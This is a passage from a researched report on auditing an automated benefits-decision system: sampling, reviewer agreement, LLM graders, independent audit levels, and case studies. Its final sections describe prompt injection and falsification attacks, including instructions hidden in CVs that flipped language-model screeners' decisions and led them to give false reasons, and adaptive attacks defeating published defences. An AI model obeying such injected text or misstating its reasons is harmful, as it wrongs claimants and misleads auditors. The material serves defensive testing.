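| Same job throughout | 9,800 | 400 | 24.5 | 4 | 98 |
| Changed jobs | 200 | 100 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 24 | 138 |

Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 4.8% (24 in 500). With them it is about 1.4%. The agency also learns that the system gets one in five job-changers wrong, which might be a reason to leave them out of the scope. (An audit of the 0.5% ceiling may need far more than 500 cases.)

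The weights are valid only if cases are selected at random within each group. A manager can add notorious cases by hand, and these may help developers find faults, but they don't represent any known number of other cases and should be left out of the error rate.

### Two blind reviewers and an adjudicator

Two reviewers then decide each case separately, without seeing each other's answers, the original caseworker's decision or the system's output. A reviewer who knows that the software refused a claim may look for grounds to refuse it, and the set would then partly measure the software's influence on reviewers. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which used a language model to detect errors in scientific hypotheses, had two raters work without seeing each other's answers or the model's, and gave them exactly the same instructions as the model. The agency should likewise give its reviewers and the software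 the same edition of the entitlement rules, or it may count a difference between editions as a mistake by the software.

Reviewers have to be qualified to judge what the law requires the agency to decide. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 40 psychiatrists who assessed 55 people claiming disability benefits in Switzerland. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, and three others watched the video and gave their own ratings. Less than half of the variation in judged work capacity came from real differences between claimants. Among claimants with the same overall score for functional limitations, the psychiatrists' estimates of remaining work capacity ranged from 5% to 100%. More intensive training, given closer to the assessments, reduced the measurement error by about 20%, but it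 was still unacceptably high. One explanation the researchers offer is that psychiatrists are experts in mental health, not in work. Before reviewers start on the real set, the agency should have them decide practice cases and measure how often they agree.

Reviewers also need a third answer besides yes and no, for files that don't contain enough information to decide. The right response to such a case is to ask for the missing document, and forcing a yes or no would put guesses into the reference set.

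The reviewer should record each answer along with the facts and the rule that led to it. In GAO's test, all ten states approved 32 of the claims, but for 22 of those they disagreed on whether the disability met the medical criteria or only equalled them. If only the answers were recorded, two reviewers at the agency would appear to agree when one refused a claim because of income and the other refused it because of a missing signature. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* include a record of who chose the labels and how they produced them, and a warning wherever labels depended on individual discretion.

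An adjudicator settles disagreements between the reviewers. A third reviewer with the same file and training would add only one more opinion, so the adjudicator should have better information. She reads both reviewers' reasons, phones the employer and consults the agency's lawyers. *Tiny Moves* used a quicker method and counted an error only when both raters had flagged it. If the agency recorded a refusal only when both reviewers refused the claim, every disputed claim would appear in the reference set as an approval, and the system would be marked wrong whenever it correctly refused one.

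A senior adjudicator isn't necessarily right. The Social Security Administration, which oversaw the ten states, also decided the claims in GAO's test. It agreed with only 76 of the 119 decisions on which at least six states had agreed, and it refused one claim that all ten had approved. GAO was testing uniformity, so it didn't establish who was right. Vague rules were part of the problem. State officials found 42 terms in the medical criteria too vague, including "moderate" and "marked". When a vague rule causes a dispute, the agency should clarify the rule and then have reviewers decide all the affected cases again. If two answers are still lawful, either should count as correct in the reference set, and the audit should report those cases separately.

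### Cohen's kappa

Before adjudication, the agency should measure how often its reviewers agreed. Suppose they have each decided 500 renewals:

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| A refuses | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The two reviewers agree on 440 cases, or 88%, but chance could account for much of that agreement. Each reviewer approves 82% of claims. If each approved 82% independently and at random, both would approve 0.82 × 0.82 = 67.2% of cases and both would refuse 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.2%, so they would agree on about 70.5%.

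Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers go beyond chance. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.88 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved 59% of the agreement possible beyond chance. This figure is much lower than 88% because, as the table shows, both reviewers refused only 60 of the 120 claims that at least one of them wanted to refuse.

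Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers had agreed on 220 approvals and 220 refusals, with the same 60 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. The agency therefore shouldn't compare kappas from sets with very different shares of refusals. It should publish the whole table along with kappa.

### How high a score can go

If each renewal has one right answer, then exactly one reviewer is wrong in each of the 60 disputes. Together they made at least 60 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, an average error rate of at least 6%. A flawless system would therefore agree with at most 94% of their decisions. No system could agree with more, because in a disputed case it can match only one reviewer. A system could match reviewer A on 99% of cases, but only by giving her answer in nearly every dispute, including the ones she got wrong.

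*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a limit that also covers larger panels and questions with more than two answers. The proof assumes that one reviewer being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For these two reviewers, its formula gives a limit of 97%, which is looser than the one from the direct count.

A single reviewer's answers thus can't be used to test a 2% ceiling, because even a perfect system would appear to be wrong at least 6% of the time when scored against an average reviewer. Adjudication improves the answer key but leaves some mistakes in it. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone caller has finished speaking, estimates how many remain in its own labels. The labels were 99.3% accurate where its two sources agreed (62.3% of the test clips) and 93.5% accurate where they disagreed, for a weighted average of 97.1%. A system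 could score well above that only by matching some of the wrong labels. The estimate rests on one person's review of 197 clips, and three of that person's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

The agency can make the same calculation. If a further check found 99% of the 440 agreed cases and 95% of the 60 adjudicated ones to be right, the answer key would be about 98.5% accurate. Its 1.5% error rate would use up most of the 2% allowance. Reviewers should therefore reopen every case in which the system and the answer key differ, without knowing which gave which answer. But reopening only those cases favours the system, because it can clear the system of apparent errors but can't uncover mistakes that the system and the reviewers share. The agency should therefore also reopen a random sample of the cases in which the system and the answer key agree.

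High agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are right, since they may all misread the overtime rule in the same way. An outsider, such as a lawyer who represents claimants, can help by checking some of the unanimous decisions.

### Keeping the answers secret and current

A system can pass a test because it was trained on some of the test cases, even if it is no better at new ones. Suppose its error rate on new cases is 4%, but 300 of the 500 test cases were in its training data, with their answers, and it has memorised them. It will make about 8 mistakes on the other 200, so its measured error rate will be 1.6%.

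Test cases can leak when a developer copies reviewed files into the model's instructions as examples, or when a supplier keeps the files it received during a test and trains the next version on them. Even if nobody has seen the cases, a team that tries twenty versions on the same 500 renewals and keeps the best can get a misleading score, because it has partly selected for luck. The agency should give developers one part of the set to learn from and keep another part sealed. It should run the sealed test itself, report only totals, forbid suppliers from keeping the files, and log each use.

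An unusually high score can be a sign that the answers have leaked. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of how well software can predict the emotions people assign to content, uses one group of human labellers to set a ceiling on the score and another to score the software. It treats a score above the ceiling by more than the margin of error as a sign of leaked answers, a ceiling set too low or a mismatch in procedure, and never as superhuman performance. The agency can also compare the system's score on old sealed cases with its score on cases that arrived after the supplier fixed the model. An error rate of 1.6% on the old cases and 4% on the new ones would suggest a leak, unless the caseload had changed.

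Keeping cases secret can prevent the people who could fix a fault from hearing about it. According to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*, USDA limits how far states' SNAP reviewers can work with their policy staff, which slows the states' response to errors. The agency could replace a quarter of its sealed cases every three months, so that none is much more than a year old, and release the retired cases to developers with the reasons for each decision. When an entitlement rule changes, the answers that depend on it are immediately out of date, and staff can use the recorded reasons to find the cases they need to review again.

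### Language models as graders

Deciding 500 cases twice costs 20,000 at 20 per review, plus the adjudicator's time. Reviewing all 10,000 renewals this way would cost 400,000 a week, more than the agency's entire current process. The agency may be tempted to have a language model grade the system's decisions instead.

How closely an automated grader matches human reviewers depends heavily on the question. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, used factual checks, such as whether a calculated value was correct or a required field was present. Its automated grader agreed with human graders on 96.2% of verdicts, while the humans agreed with each other on 99.8%. In *GDPval* (2025), experts judged which of several pieces of professional work was better. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time. *A Scoping Review of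 LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 49 studies, with agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. A language model might therefore check payslip arithmetic well but judge a claimant's reasons poorly.

When human experts agree little with each other, a model that comes close to their level of agreement hasn't achieved much. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports agreement on classifying chatbots' replies to users' objections, with a kappa of 0.52 between a model and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. Newer models may be better graders than the ones in these studies, but no model can agree with both experts when they disagree with each other.

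A grader may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between a model and humans grading answers to legal questions. The model failed answers that humans had passed in 10.8% of cases, and passed answers that humans had failed in only 0.9%. The answers' error rate was therefore 37.9% by the model's grades and 28% by the humans'. If a model grading benefits decisions mostly made the opposite mistake, wrong refusals would go undetected.

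Developers don't always check their graders carefully. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of AI-written appeal judgments, calls its grader's alignment with experts "robust" based on 50 cases and a kappa of 0.452. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a grader working from notes on what a good result should contain, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies and found that 13 had no human evaluators. They also warn that a grader and a system from the same model family may have the same gaps in their knowledge, so both can be wrong when they agree. Adding more graders doesn't solve this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compared several models as graders of an AI dental hygiene coach, concludes that such comparisons can't show whether any of the graders is correct, and that the expert needed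 to check them may also be wrong.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes using a model to supplement human reviewers rather than replace them. The model grades every case, people review a random sample, and the difference between their error rates on that sample is used to correct the model's overall rate. Suppose the model flags 300 of the agency's 10,000 decisions as wrong, or 3%. In a random sample of 500 from the 10,000, it flags 15, but the reviewers find 19 errors. The difference is 4 in 500, or 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.8%. Because the sample is random, the correction works even if the model grades poorly, though the estimate is then less precise.

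The savings depend on how well the model predicts the human ratings, and there are none if it doesn't predict them at all. If it accounts for 70% of their variation, Kim calculates that 2,000 model grades and 65 human reviews give an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews alone. At least 60 human reviews would be needed even with unlimited model grades. Kim also recommends more human reviews where the model is a weaker grader, and cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models (kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. At the agency, that would mean reviewing a larger share of the refusals that depend on a claimant's reasons than of those that depend on adding up payslips. If the supplier changes the grading model, the agency needs a new human sample.

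## Auditing accuracy independently

An independent auditor should run the system on the agency's sealed set of reviewed renewals and count the errors. The supplier would do this for free, but it loses the contract if the count is too high. The head of benefits isn't neutral either, because on the earlier figures the system saves her department 240,000 a week.

### Payment, cases and publication

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how outsiders should examine frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. By their standard, a company's internal audit department isn't independent enough. They want the auditor's fee to be the same whatever the auditor finds, but an auditor who hopes for more work from the same client still has a reason to be lenient. Other professions see a threat to independence once one client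 supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below that threshold, since they have so few possible clients. They call for research into arrangements in which the audited company doesn't pay the auditor at all. In the meantime, they would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require staff to wait before moving between the auditor and the company.

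A public agency has an easier way out, because a government audit office can choose the auditor and pay the fee.

The auditor should also select the cases, since a supplier could leave out the difficult ones. The auditor also needs the right to publish the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. The agency's contract could give the supplier ten working days to point out factual errors, but no power to delay or block the report.

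### What each level of access allows

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; they query the system from outside and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
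| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; they see part of the system's inner workings, test logs and incident records, and interview staff | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; they see everything inside the models and can examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or involves several parties |
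| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; they also inspect hardware and make unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible in January 2026. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

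The levels are for frontier developers, and at the higher ones auditors assess whether a whole company can be trusted. A benefits agency has a narrower question. Its auditor can count wrong refusals with only outside access, by sending in cases and comparing the answers with the reference set. But with only that access, the auditor has to take the supplier's word that the tested version is the one in use. At AAL-2, auditors check this themselves. The agency's auditor could do so by resubmitting 200 audited cases to the live software, with the letters and payments blocked, and seeing whether the answers match.

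An audit also needs logs of the forms that the software discards before they reach the model. If the software discards 400 unreadable forms a week, an audit of only the model's decisions will miss all 400 claimants.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the auditor checks 150 random renewals and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

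(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit finds no errors in 150 cases, the error rate is probably below 3/150, or 2%. Finding none in 50 cases only shows that the rate is probably below 6%.

This limit puts the whole 5% risk on one side, because the agency doesn't mind if the system is better than it looks. It is therefore slightly lower than the top of the two-sided interval used earlier (3.4% instead of 3.6% for 10 errors in 500).

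If the sample contains errors, the auditor needs a statistical table or a short computer program to find the upper limit on the error rate. With 3 errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is about 2.6%, so the system fails the 2% ceiling. With 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the observed rate is still 1%, but the limit is about 1.7%, so the system passes.

The auditor can work out beforehand how many errors the ceiling allows, and how likely a good system is to pass:

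| Random cases | Most errors that still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Cost of two reviews per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 20% | 12,000 |
| 500 | 4 | 44% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 40,000 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% | 80,000 |

In every row, a system whose true error rate is 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a small audit is no more likely than a large one to let a bad system through. But a small audit rejects most good systems, and a supplier who fails on 300 cases may reasonably blame bad luck. Reviewing 2,000 cases costs a third of what the system would save in one week, so the agency has little excuse for a small sample.

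### Refusals and small groups

The ceiling on wrong refusals, 0.5% of entitled claimants, is harder to test. By the 3/*n* rule, the auditor would have to check 600 entitled claimants and find no wrong refusals. A system with half the permitted rate would pass this test only 22% of the time.

An audit for wrong refusals needs far fewer cases if it samples only refusals. The system refuses about 990 claims a week, and the ceiling allows 45 wrong refusals, or 4.5% of them. If the auditor draws 300 refusals at random, the system passes if at most 7 are wrong. The system tabulated at the start, which got 90 of its 990 refusals wrong, would have about 27 wrong and fail clearly. A random sample of 300 renewals of all kinds would contain only two or three of that system's wrong refusals.

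An auditor who checks extra refusals has to weight the results, as with the job-changers earlier. Suppose the auditor finds 5 errors in 500 approvals and 45 in 500 refusals. The raw error rate is 5%, but the weighted rate is 1.8%, because approvals are far more common. The upper limit on that rate is still well above 2%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the approvals, where each reviewed case represents 18 others, so checking even more refusals would barely reduce it.

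Small groups of claimants need their own samples. If 5% of claimants use an interpreter, 1,000 random renewals will include about 50 of them, and even if the auditor finds no errors in those 50, the group's error rate could still be 6%. The auditor needs at least 150 interpreter cases to test whether the rate is below a 2% ceiling.

Auditors can also test too many groups. Suppose they compare 20 groups with everyone else and treat a gap as real if chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time. Even if there are no real gaps, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the comparisons are independent. It is better to choose a few groups beforehand, each for a specific reason. For example, an audit of a document reader might test handwritten forms separately because the system may struggle with them.

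The agency also has to decide how large a gap matters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes draft rules for insurers in Colorado under which a gap in approval rates counted only if it was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05) and larger than five percentage points. The size threshold keeps an insurer with millions of customers from failing over a difference that is statistically significant but trivial. Five points would be far too large a margin for the agency's wrong refusals, because one group could be wrongly refused at ten times the permitted rate without the gap exceeding it.

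### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before opening the sealed cases, the auditor should write down the sample size, the groups, the exclusions and the definition of an error. Someone who has already seen the results can find good reasons for the choices that give the answer they want. For example, if the system decides 900 of 1,000 cases, makes 18 errors and passes the other 100 to a person, its error rate is 2% of the cases it decided but 1.8% of all the cases it received.

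The plan should also specify when the audit ends. If the supplier can commission five audits and publish the best, a system with a true error rate of 2% has up to a 23% chance of passing. An auditor who keeps adding cases until the upper limit falls below 2% also raises the chance that such a system passes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

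Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 septic patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

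University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after the clinician intervened. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The Michigan definition is more useful because a hospital buys the model to learn about sepsis before its doctors suspect it. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did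 no better than chance on data from before patients had received any treatment or tests.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first model found AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version on their own patients' data, and it uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. It outperformed the first version at every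 site.

The sites still differed a lot. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients. The study also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients fell ill within the first hour and had no blood count, which the model needs to be reliable. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

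The 2026 study also has weaknesses. The model was already in use, so its alerts may have prompted some of the tests and treatments that count towards a sepsis diagnosis, which would make it look more accurate than it is. All four sites had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how accurate it would be at a hospital that installs it as delivered. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

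### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, the unemployment insurance system described earlier, cost Michigan $47 million. A state report described it as designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The state re-examined 22,427 findings and 20,965 were false, which is the source of the 93% error rate given earlier, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

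If the state chose the cases it expected to be wrong, 93% overstates the error rate for the system as a whole. But even if every finding it left out was correct, at least 39% of the fraud findings were wrong (20,965 of 53,633). At that rate, an auditor who drew 20 fraud findings at random would have expected about eight false ones, and the chance of drawing none would have been around 1 in 20,000. An agency can often find out in an afternoon that a system is failing badly, though it needs hundreds of cases to show that one is good enough.

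Officials had other warnings. Government Technology reports that, according to state records, they should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped running the system without human checks in August 2015. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) says the state auditor found that appeals had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases. That figure can't give an error rate for all the findings, but it should have led to an immediate check of those that had not been appealed. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to give adequate notice in 2014, so many of the accused never had a proper chance to appeal.

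The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also had a financial interest in the findings. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, its contingent fund, made up mostly of fines from fraud claims, grew from $3.1 million to $155 million after 2011. The report doesn't show that officials ignored errors for the money, but an agency that collects the fines shouldn't be the only one checking whether people owe them. The re-examination was a joint effort with the US Department of Labor, and the state's Auditor General published critical reports in February and April 2016. By then agency employees had started reviewing fraud findings, and the agency kept using MiDAS with that check. The agency announced in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) that the state would replace the system.

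### Language models as job screeners

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited four language models as screeners of job applications. The researchers took 14 job descriptions and had another model write a CV for each that met only the essential requirements. They then made variants by removing up to three essential qualifications or adding up to three desirable ones, making 210 CVs in all. Fifteen experts checked the job criteria and the intended order of the CVs, with average agreement of 81%. Because the researchers had built in the differences, they knew which CV was stronger without waiting to see who did the job well.

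The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, while yes-or-no answers often didn't change. When the researchers removed three essential qualifications for a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, yet it still shortlisted the candidate every time. The scores weren't comparable between models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for one and 73 for two others, so an employer that changed models and kept its old cut-off would apply a different standard. When the researchers asked for the stronger of two candidates, all four models chose correctly more often if the stronger one came second. Two of them chose correctly less than half the time if the stronger one came first.

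Changing the names on the CVs, including surnames associated with disadvantaged castes in India, made no statistically significant difference to scores overall, but individual scores could still differ. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same CV with two qualifications missing. Other differences went the opposite way, so the average difference between groups can be near zero even when a model scores individuals inconsistently.

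The researchers also tested instructions from people with no authority to change the rules. Without protection, the models followed about 65% of such requests from unauthorised staff and up to about 96% of those hidden in CVs. Clear permissions and markings cut these figures to about 1% and under 6%, although one model kept following hidden instructions under a defence that worked on others. In all 93 cases where an instruction reversed the decision, the model's stated reasons had new faults, such as falsely stating that the candidate met a requirement. An auditor who reads only the system's explanations could therefore approve a manipulated decision.

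The 16,800 results in the main experiment aren't all independent, because each model judged each CV 20 times and the CVs all descend from 14 originals. Treating repeated runs as independent cases could badly mislead the agency. If its auditor ran 150 renewals 20 times each without an error, applying the 3/*n* rule to all 3,000 results would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate. The correct limit is 2%, because the auditor tested only 150 claimants' circumstances. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether the system is consistent.

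Roy and colleagues recommend that employers test the model and the decision rule together for each job. They used synthetic CVs, so they couldn't test whether the screeners would pick people who turn out to be good at the work.

### Audits required by law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor examine the tools every year and to post the results on their website. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool, what it assesses, and how to request another process, according to DCI Consulting's summary, *NYC Local Law 144*.

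The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool selected the right people, and even choosing people by lottery would give a ratio close to 1. The audit also covers only race and gender, so *Null Compliance* uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead.

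Compliance has been poor as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A public register of tools in use would let inspectors see which audits were missing.

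New York City has promised to adopt most of the State Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

Illinois regulates the outcome more directly. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, require employers to give notice about AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions. Posting an audit doesn't fulfill an employer's duty under such a prohibition. The employer still needs to measure what its tool does to know whether it is breaking the law.

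### Whether audits lend unearned credibility

Critics can fairly object that a weak audit is worse than none. Applicants who see the word "audited" may assume that someone has checked whether the tool judges them correctly, when the auditor has only compared selection rates. Managers may stop asking questions once they have a certificate. Brundage and colleagues want many more audits but also worry about them becoming a box-ticking exercise. They report that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

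One reply is that without outside audits people would have to rely on the supplier's figures. Hospitals had Epic's numbers for the first sepsis model for years before the Michigan study. Outside checks can also support a supplier's claim and make it more believable, as they did with the second version. Another reply is that clear labels can prevent false reassurance. An assurance level of AAL-1, for example, shows that the auditor took most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason.

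These replies work better for the sepsis studies than for New York's audits. The Michigan researchers measured what hospitals needed to know, and they could publish a bad result. A New York employer can meet its duty with a ratio that doesn't measure accuracy, and it may escape notice if it publishes nothing. Applicants wouldn't learn much from more audits of that kind. A label helps only if people read it, and most applicants won't look up what an impact ratio leaves out.

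The agency can avoid much of the problem by making the result specific. Its auditor might write that version 4.2 made 10 errors in 1,000 renewals drawn at random from May's eligible cases, that the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.7%, and that the system passed a separate test for wrong refusals on a sample of 300 refusals. The auditor should state on the same page that they didn't test the system on forged documents or hidden instructions, and that the result doesn't apply to any other version. The agency shouldn't shorten this to "independently audited" on its website.

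## Testing against deliberate manipulation

An accuracy audit measures errors in the cases that happen to arrive, but some applicants will design their cases to get the result they want. Suppose two of the agency's 10,000 claimants this week have learned to prepare a payslip that the software always approves. A random audit of 1,000 of the week's renewals has an 81% chance of including neither. By next month the two may have told 200 friends, and the audit's results will no longer describe the caseload.

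Doctronic's software renews prescriptions in a pilot in Utah. The company told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The article also reports a concern that patients with substance use disorders could manipulate automated systems to get drugs. The 99.2% figure comes from ordinary patients, so it doesn't measure how well the AI resists manipulation.

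### A threat model for the agency

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they would gain and what they are able to do. The agency's might start like this:

| Who | What they gain | What they can submit | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant who isn't entitled | A renewed benefit | A form, payslips, letters | A few times per renewal |
| Dishonest adviser who files for clients | A fee for each approval | Documents for hundreds of people | Hundreds of times a week |
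| Fraud ring with stolen identities | Payments to many accounts | Whole invented files | Once or more per identity |
| Someone with a grudge against a claimant | A refusal for that claimant | A letter or tip-off | Rarely |

An adviser to many claimants is more dangerous than a claimant acting alone because she can compare results across clients and reuse whatever works. It is easy to forget the person with a grudge who wants someone else's claim denied, since most fraud controls are designed to catch only wrong approvals.

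Attackers also learn from refusal letters. If a letter states that the employer's address is wrong, a forger will correct it. But an honest claimant needs the same information to appeal, so the agency can't keep its reasons secret. It can state the fact and the rule behind a refusal and leave out the model's confidence score.

The agency should assume that attackers know how its system works. Its tender documents probably name the supplier, and anyone can rent access to a commercial language model. An attacker could practise on a similar model for weeks and send the agency only the document that worked best.

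### Hidden instructions and false evidence

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. It works because the model receives both the operator's instructions and the claimant's documents as text and can't reliably distinguish between them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls these models "inherently confusable" and warns that no product can fully remove the risk.

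Better resistance to injection doesn't protect against false evidence. A forged payslip contains no instructions, and a model that reads it correctly will still reach the wrong decision. The agency has to check the figures with someone other than the claimant, as it would if a caseworker were deciding.

An attacker can also use an injection to make the model record something false. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on synthetic compliance documents containing injections. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% against a small open model. Against GPT-4o, an older model, attempts to override its instructions worked in 30% of trials, while attempts to make it record false information worked in every trial. An agency that tested GPT-4o only for instruction overrides would have missed its greater vulnerability to falsification.

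A defence must also let honest claims through. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether a system still completes its intended task, both under attack and on clean documents. Suppose the agency's filter wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants' payslips. If the system refuses those claims, it adds 90 wrong refusals a week, twice the harm ceiling. Flagged claims should go to a caseworker instead.

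### Fixed and adaptive tests

The simplest security test runs a fixed list of known attacks and counts how many work. An adaptive attacker instead uses each of the system's responses to revise the next attempt.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The rates below are shares of attacked scenarios.

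| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions or markings keep the model to its task | Above 95% for two, up to 98% for the third |
| Training (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | A separate detector screens the text | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden checks (2) | A secret test reveals whether an injection has taken effect | Up to 95% for one; attackers also bypassed the other |

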